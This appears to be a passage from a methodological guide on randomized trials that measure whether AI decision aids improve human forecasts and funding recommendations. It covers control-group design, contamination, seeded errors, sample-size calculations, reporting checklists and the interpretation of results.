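Even a ban on AI in the control group would be hard to enforce. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models, warns that people in a control group may meet AI in their search results or use it outside study hours. Researchers should record such use but still compare the groups as they were randomly assigned. If they dropped the control analysts who had used a chatbot, the remaining ones might differ from the AI group in skill or diligence.

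Both groups should fill in the same form. *Computer-Based Driving in Dementia Decision Tool With Mail Support* tested software that advises doctors on whether patients with dementia can drive. Doctors in both groups had to enter data about their patients, because filling in a checklist can itself change what a doctor does. If the aid prompts analysts to list reasons against a project, the control group should get that prompt too.

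The software should also compute the AI's advice for the control group and keep it hidden, like the silent alerts in the first kidney trial. Otherwise, decisions that people would have made anyway can look like the AI's influence. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Wisconsin in which a judge decided whether to require cash bail from people who had been arrested. The judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases. The judge's decisions matched the recommendations 75.5% of the time when they were visible and 69.9% of the time when they were hidden. Showing the advice therefore raised agreement by less than six percentage points, and it did not reduce the judge's errors.

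Researchers can also use the stored advice to measure how the AI would have done alone, without recruiting more participants. In the bail trial, always following the algorithm would have produced more errors than the judge made in predicting who would miss a court date or commit a violent crime. In the funding trial, researchers can calculate the Brier score of the AI's probabilities and see whether the analysts improve on it.

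### Randomizing decisions, people or teams

The cheapest design randomly selects which proposals each analyst sees advice on, so differences in skill between analysts cancel out. Its weakness, as with the kidney alerts and the colonoscopy software, is that using the aid may change how analysts work without it, which would distort the comparison.

People may also respond differently to advice they see all the time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) calculates how much this can distort a trial's results. In an example based on one of its models, an AI gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time. Seeing its advice makes users 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it, and constant use adds another 20 points. Each extra point of agreement adds 0.6 points of accuracy, because 80% of the changed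 answers become right and 20% become wrong.

Suppose that showing users AI advice on every decision raises their agreement with the AI by 30 points and their accuracy by 18, partly because they form a habit of agreeing. In a trial that shows advice on a random half of decisions, that habit becomes only half as strong. Agreement then rises by 20 points and accuracy by 12, so the trial understates the benefit by a third. If users instead lose trust whenever they see the AI make a mistake, the trial overstates the benefit, because they see fewer mistakes than they would with advice on every decision.

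*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) describes how a judge who sees advice in only a few cases may ignore it altogether, to treat all cases consistently. A trial could then find no effect from a tool that would change many decisions if the judge saw its advice in every case.

These are mathematical models, and a test in the bail trial found no such carry-over, though the test may have been too weak to detect it. Researchers should still at least consider the problem. Of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with repeated exposure.

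Randomizing people avoids these problems, because each analyst either always has the aid or never has it. But control analysts may still hear from colleagues what the AI thinks, which researchers call contamination. If 30% of the effect leaks to the control group, a true difference of 0.02 in the Brier score appears as 0.014, and detecting it takes about twice as many people (1/0.7² = 2.04). Adding people makes the difference easier to detect, but the estimate is still too small.

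Randomizing whole teams or offices prevents most of this leakage but requires a larger trial. *Evaluation of a decision aid for prenatal testing of fetal abnormalities* cites a proposal to randomize groups when contamination is likely to exceed 30%. That rule of thumb is reasonable given the calculation above, since clustering can also double the number of people a trial needs.

Another option is to randomize topics. *From assessment to improvement of elderly care in general practice*, the plan for a trial with only six primary-care centres, considers giving each doctor computer advice on a random selection of care rules. Each doctor would serve as a control for the remaining rules. In a trial of a reasoning aid, an analyst could have the aid for vaccine proposals but not for farming ones. This works only if what people learn on one topic doesn't help them on another, and general habits such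 as checking base rates would probably help on both.

The analysts in the example work separately, so the trial randomizes people. If they discussed proposals at a weekly meeting, it should randomize teams.

### What to record

Over ten weeks, each analyst judges 40 proposals drawn at random from a pool of 200. This is what the software might record for one of them:

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
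| First probability and recommendation | 35%, decline |
| AI's advice | 60% |
| Final probability and recommendation | 55%, fund |
| Action | The foundation pays the grant |
| Result | The ministry approves the vaccine |

The analyst's Brier score on this proposal improves from 0.42 to 0.20, and the new recommendation gains $150,000. Researchers don't need to ask about confidence separately, because a 35% probability of approval is the same as 65% confidence that the ministry will not approve the vaccine. The analyst's confidence fell from 65% to 55% while the forecast improved, so a survey that measured success by increased confidence would have recorded a failure.

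Committing to a first answer may change how people treat the advice, so the software should ask for one on only a random third of the proposals. Researchers can use that third to calculate the two reliance ratios, and compare it with the rest to see whether asking for a first answer changed the results. The control group should get a second look at the same share of proposals, since people may improve just by thinking again.

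Recording what the foundations did is harder, because each proposal has about 100 recommendations but can receive only one decision. One solution is to pick one analyst at random for each proposal and follow that person's recommendation. This gives analysts a reason to take the task seriously, because any recommendation could be the one followed. Random selection also splits the real decisions between the groups, with about 100 based on recommendations from the AI group and 100 on those from the control group.

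Researchers can use these decisions to study how the projects turn out, but they face the selective labels problem. They can see whether a funded project succeeded, but not whether a declined one would have. Suppose each group funds 50 projects, of which 34 succeed in the AI group and 30 in the control group. The AI group funded four fewer failures. Nobody knows how many good projects either group declined. But because the proposals were divided at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of good ones, so the AI group must have declined about four fewer of them.

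Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that this reasoning gives the difference in error rates between people with and without advice, even when nobody can calculate either rate. The reasoning assumes that the advice affects a project only through the funding decision. If the foundation passed the AI's criticisms on to applicants, they might improve their projects, which would invalidate the comparison. With only 100 proposals in each group, a difference of four could also easily be due to chance.

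### Seeded errors and a test without the aid

The earlier trial put wrong advice into half the cases. Researchers can set a more realistic error rate by first running the aid on past proposals and counting its serious mistakes. If it makes a serious mistake in about 5% of cases, each analyst should see two planted errors among 42 proposals. With 251 analysts in the AI group, that still gives about 500 chances to catch a mistake, enough to estimate the share they catch to within about five percentage points.

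Researchers should put the seeded errors in the aid's advice on two extra proposals from the foundations' archives, where no money is at stake. The control group should judge these proposals without advice, to show how often analysts would have been wrong anyway. Researchers should leave both proposals out of the primary measure. If wrong advice worsened the Brier score by 0.20 on 5% of proposals, it would worsen the average by 0.01 and cancel half of the improvement the trial is designed to detect. The primary measure should still include the aid's natural mistakes on the other 40 proposals.

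An ethics board has to approve the deception. Researchers can use the consent form to warn analysts that some advice may contain deliberate mistakes, without identifying which, though this will probably make the analysts more careful than ordinary users. After the last test, the researchers should show everyone which advice was false and give them the correct facts. Otherwise some analysts will return to their normal work with a false belief about a vaccine.

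At the end of the trial, both groups should judge ten new proposals without the aid. If the AI group does worse than the control group, a second test a month later would help show whether the AI group has lost skill or has only formed a temporary habit of waiting for advice.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a more informative design in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and others start using it or lose it at different times. Comparing long-time users with people who have just started shows the effect of getting used to the tool. Comparing people who have just lost it with those who never had it shows whether skill has changed.

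The drawback of this design is that each comparison uses only some of the participants. In simulations where users gradually came to agree with the AI more, it estimated the overall benefit better than randomizing decisions did, but only with at least about 175 people if this habit of agreeing was strong, 833 if it was moderate and 3,678 if it was weak. With about 500 analysts, two fixed groups and a final test are safer unless a pilot study has found a strong effect of habit.

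### How many people the trial needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% significance level. This means that if the true effect is as large as they assume, they have an 80% chance of detecting it, and if there is no effect, they have a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Consider first a medical trial that follows patients to their outcomes. In the invented example of a useful tool with a small effect, the tool prevented a net 3.1 bad outcomes per 1,000 decisions. If 2.0% of patients would otherwise have a bad outcome, the rate falls to 1.69%. The number of patients needed in each group is

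n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The answer is about 29,500.

That assumes the trial randomizes patients one by one. If it randomizes clinicians, patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of all variation in outcomes that is due to differences between clinicians. With *m* patients per clinician and a correlation of *r*, the trial must be larger by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 90 patients per clinician, about the average in the AI Consult trial, and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is 1.89. The trial then needs about 55,800 patients per group, which means 620 clinicians per group, compared with about 50 in AI Consult.

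The funding trial compares average Brier scores, so it uses a different formula:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD/difference)²

If analysts' average scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 0.08, detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 251 analysts per group. Each makes 40 forecasts, so the trial collects about 10,000 forecasts per group. A foundation with 60 analysts could reliably detect only differences of about 0.058 or more, which few aids are likely to produce.

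*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI, because early false positives can mislead a young field. Trials that use this level need samples about 70% larger.

| Difference to detect | Per group, 5% level | Per group, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes fall from 2.0% to 1.69%, patients randomized | 29,500 | 50,200 |
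| The same fall, clinicians with 90 patients each randomized | 55,800 | 94,800 |
| Brier score improves by 0.02 | 251 | 426 |

Testing whether the aid helps beginners more than experts takes roughly four times as many people as testing whether it helps on average. Researchers can recruit fewer people if they measure skill before randomization. If analysts first forecast some practice questions, and their practice scores have a correlation of 0.5 with their trial scores, adjusting for the practice scores cuts the number needed from 251 to 188.

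The formula also has a less obvious gap, because it accounts for chance in choosing analysts but not questions. Suppose the aid's effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.06. If all 251 analysts in each group answered the same 40 questions, the power to detect an average benefit across questions of this kind would be about 39% instead of 80%, and adding analysts could never raise it to 80%. Drawing each analyst's 40 questions from a pool of 200 would raise the power to about 67%, and increasing each group to 388 analysts would then raise it to 80%.

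*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies of how AI helps people should aim to describe richly how it changes their behaviour, and that seeking statistical power "does not make sense". Such descriptions are valuable in a pilot study, where watching ten analysts may reveal that none of them can find the AI's sources. But they can't show whether forecasts improved by 0.02, because that difference is too small to notice by watching.

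### The price of the smaller trial

A trial with 502 analysts is much cheaper than one with 59,000 patients, but it measures a score instead of a result. Before anyone can treat a better score as a benefit, they need evidence that raising the score improves results.

Evidence that improving Brier scores also improves results has to come from trials that measure both. Analysts with better scores may choose more successful projects because they are more experienced, and experience may help them in other ways. If the aids that improve scores most also improve results most across several such trials, later trials can rely on the score with some confidence, though the link may not hold for a new kind of aid or decision.

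The worked example shows how a forecast can improve without changing the decision. Suppose a vaccine has a 95% chance of approval. An analyst estimates 80% without the aid and 95% with it. The expected Brier score improves by 0.0225, more than the smallest improvement the trial was designed to detect, but the analyst recommends funding either way. An aid that helped only on easy proposals like this one would pass the trial without changing any decisions.

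The trial therefore also calculates the value of each recommendation. This covers the step from forecast to decision but not from decision to result. The $250,000 is the foundations' guess at what trained nurses are worth if the ministry approves the vaccine. To check that guess, somebody has to find out how many more people the nurses vaccinated and how many illnesses that prevented.

### Questions without an answer key

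Many important questions, such as whether a foundation should work on vaccines at all, have no answer that researchers can check in time. For these questions, researchers can use four partial substitutes for a known answer.

One way to test an aid for long-term decisions is to ask related questions that resolve soon. For example, if a ten-year programme depends on cheap vaccines, analysts can forecast next year's vaccine prices. But an aid that is good at finding recent news may do well on these questions without improving judgements about the next decade. Choosing events that the long-term plan depends on reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

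Past cases give quick results even for questions that take years to settle, since a proposal from 2016 already has a ten-year record. The AI must not know how the case ended, so researchers should use unpublished files, turn off web search, and check whether the model can say what happened. A model that can't may still have learned relevant facts about the period. Someone may also have edited the files later in ways that hint at the result, and foundations usually have records of whether a project succeeded only if they funded it.

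Experts can grade the reasoning behind each recommendation without knowing who had the aid. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests using graders with no other role in the study, showing them the answers in random order, and setting a minimum level of agreement between them, such as 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Graders who agree can still be wrong, since experts in a field may share the same mistakes. They may also recognise AI-assisted writing or give higher marks to fuller answers. Editing all recommendations to the same length and format would help.

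Later reversals, such as a foundation ending a grant early or funding a project it had declined, are a sign that something went wrong with a decision, but counting them is risky in a trial of AI aids. People who feel sure of a decision have less reason to look at it again, so an aid that raised confidence without improving judgement could reduce reversals and look like a success. Some reversals are also sensible responses to new events. The remedy is to have every decision reviewed on a fixed date by other people who don't know which analysts had the aid.

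Several substitute measures are better than one, provided their weaknesses differ. Finding more news could by itself improve forecasts that resolve soon, and polished writing could by itself raise blinded grades, but neither alone would explain an improvement in both.

### Updates, alerts and stopping rules

A provider may update its model during a trial, so that later analysts test a different aid from earlier ones. The simplest protection is to use a fixed version of the model. If the aid gives written advice without a conversation, the organisers can also generate the advice for each proposal once and show the same text to every analyst in the AI group. If the provider withdraws the fixed version, the organisers should switch everyone on the same day, run both versions on the same stored proposals to see how much the advice changed, and report the results from before and after the switch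 separately.

A fixed version may be out of date by the time the results appear. The organisers could instead test the service with its provider's updates as they arrive. This is reasonable if they decide on it in advance, but the result then describes the service over the period of the trial and can't show which version helped.

The aid may also interrupt analysts with warnings, for example that a safety study is missing. Too many warnings would risk alert fatigue. Before the trial, the organisers can run the aid silently on past proposals and set its threshold so that it shows, say, at most one warning per ten proposals. They should keep that limit during the trial, because a different number of warnings could change how people respond to each one. In one of Raji and Liu's models, people respond less as they see more high-risk warnings. If a trial shows advice on only half of decisions,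 people see about half the warnings, so the trial could miss fatigue that would appear in full use. Randomizing people rather than decisions avoids this, because the AI group sees every warning.

The plan should also say when the trial can stop early. If researchers test the results after each fifth of the data comes in and stop as soon as they see p < 0.05, their chance of a false positive is about 14% instead of 5%. One common rule is to stop early for benefit only if p is below 0.001.

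Stopping for harm should be easier, but in the funding trial the forecasts take up to six months to resolve, and the analysts will have finished by then, so the organisers need earlier warning signs. They could pause the trial if analysts follow nearly all the seeded errors, if the aid cites nonexistent sources in more than a set share of its answers, or if many more people drop out of one group than the other. An independent committee should decide whether to continue, because the aid's developers have an interest in the outcome.

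### Reporting guidelines

Two checklists for medical trials are also useful outside medicine. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, set out CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the 2010 version of CONSORT, a 25-item checklist for randomized trials in general. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should state which version of the AI they used and whether it changed, how users were meant to act on its output, what skills users needed, and what mistakes the AI made. CONSORT-AI leaves out systems that keep learning during use, because its creators knew of no real examples in healthcare in 2020. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* has since replaced the 2010 version of CONSORT with a 30-item list that includes a new section on open science.

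DECIDE-AI covers the earlier stage, when a few clinicians try a system on real patients. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) lists its 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. A control group is optional at this stage because the aim is to find safety problems and learn how people use the system. The experts who developed the guideline accepted that researchers can improve the system during an early study if they report the changes, but some considered such changes impermissible in a trial that compares groups.

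Vasey and colleagues warn that following a reporting guideline does not make a study good. A trial could satisfy every item in CONSORT-AI and still fail to distinguish better decisions from greater confidence, because none of the 14 items covers users' confidence or their answers before they saw the advice. DECIDE-AI leaves out users' trust in the system because there was no agreed way to measure it. A trial of a reasoning aid should therefore report the relevant items from both checklists, along with users' first answers, their final probabilities and the AI's own score.

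Researchers should specify the users, the comparison and the period when they state the main result. For example, they could write, "Among funding analysts, access to this version of the aid improved the average Brier score by 0.020 over ten weeks (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.034), compared with their usual tools." This result would not show whether other users or later versions would see the same improvement, or whether the people the foundations are trying to help would benefit.

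### What each result would mean

The organisers should agree on how to interpret the results before they see them. More than one row of this table may apply to the same trial.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Confidence rises, but Brier scores and recommendations do not improve | The aid makes analysts surer without improving their decisions |
| Confidence rises, and Brier scores and recommendations improve | The aid improves these decisions, and at least some of the extra confidence may be justified; calibration shows how much |
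| Confidence stays the same or falls, but Brier scores and recommendations improve | The aid improves these decisions, and a survey of confidence would have missed it |
| Analysts predict more events correctly, but Brier scores get worse | The aid makes analysts more accurate but overconfident, so its value depends on the threshold for acting |
| Brier scores improve, but recommendations are worth no more | The better forecasts did not cross the 40% threshold, or analysts did not act on them |
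| Recommendations are worth more, but Brier scores do not improve | The aid may help near the threshold, but luck is a serious alternative, so the trial needs repeating |
| Analysts with the aid beat the control group but not the AI alone | The aid helps, but analysts would have forecast better by copying it |
| The AI group does better on ordinary proposals and worse on those with seeded errors | The aid helps while serious mistakes are rare, and could do harm if they became common |
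| The AI group does better with the aid and worse than the control group without it | The benefit depends on keeping access to the aid |
| The benefit shrinks or grows over the ten weeks | Analysts may be using the aid differently, or later proposals may suit it less or more; staggered starting dates would be needed to tell |
| No clear difference, and the interval includes an improvement of 0.02 | The trial is inconclusive |
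| No clear difference, and the interval excludes an improvement of 0.02 | This version does not help these analysts enough to matter by the standard set in advance |
| Forecasts and recommendations improve, but nobody follows the projects | Decisions improved by the foundations' own valuation; whether anyone is healthier is unknown |
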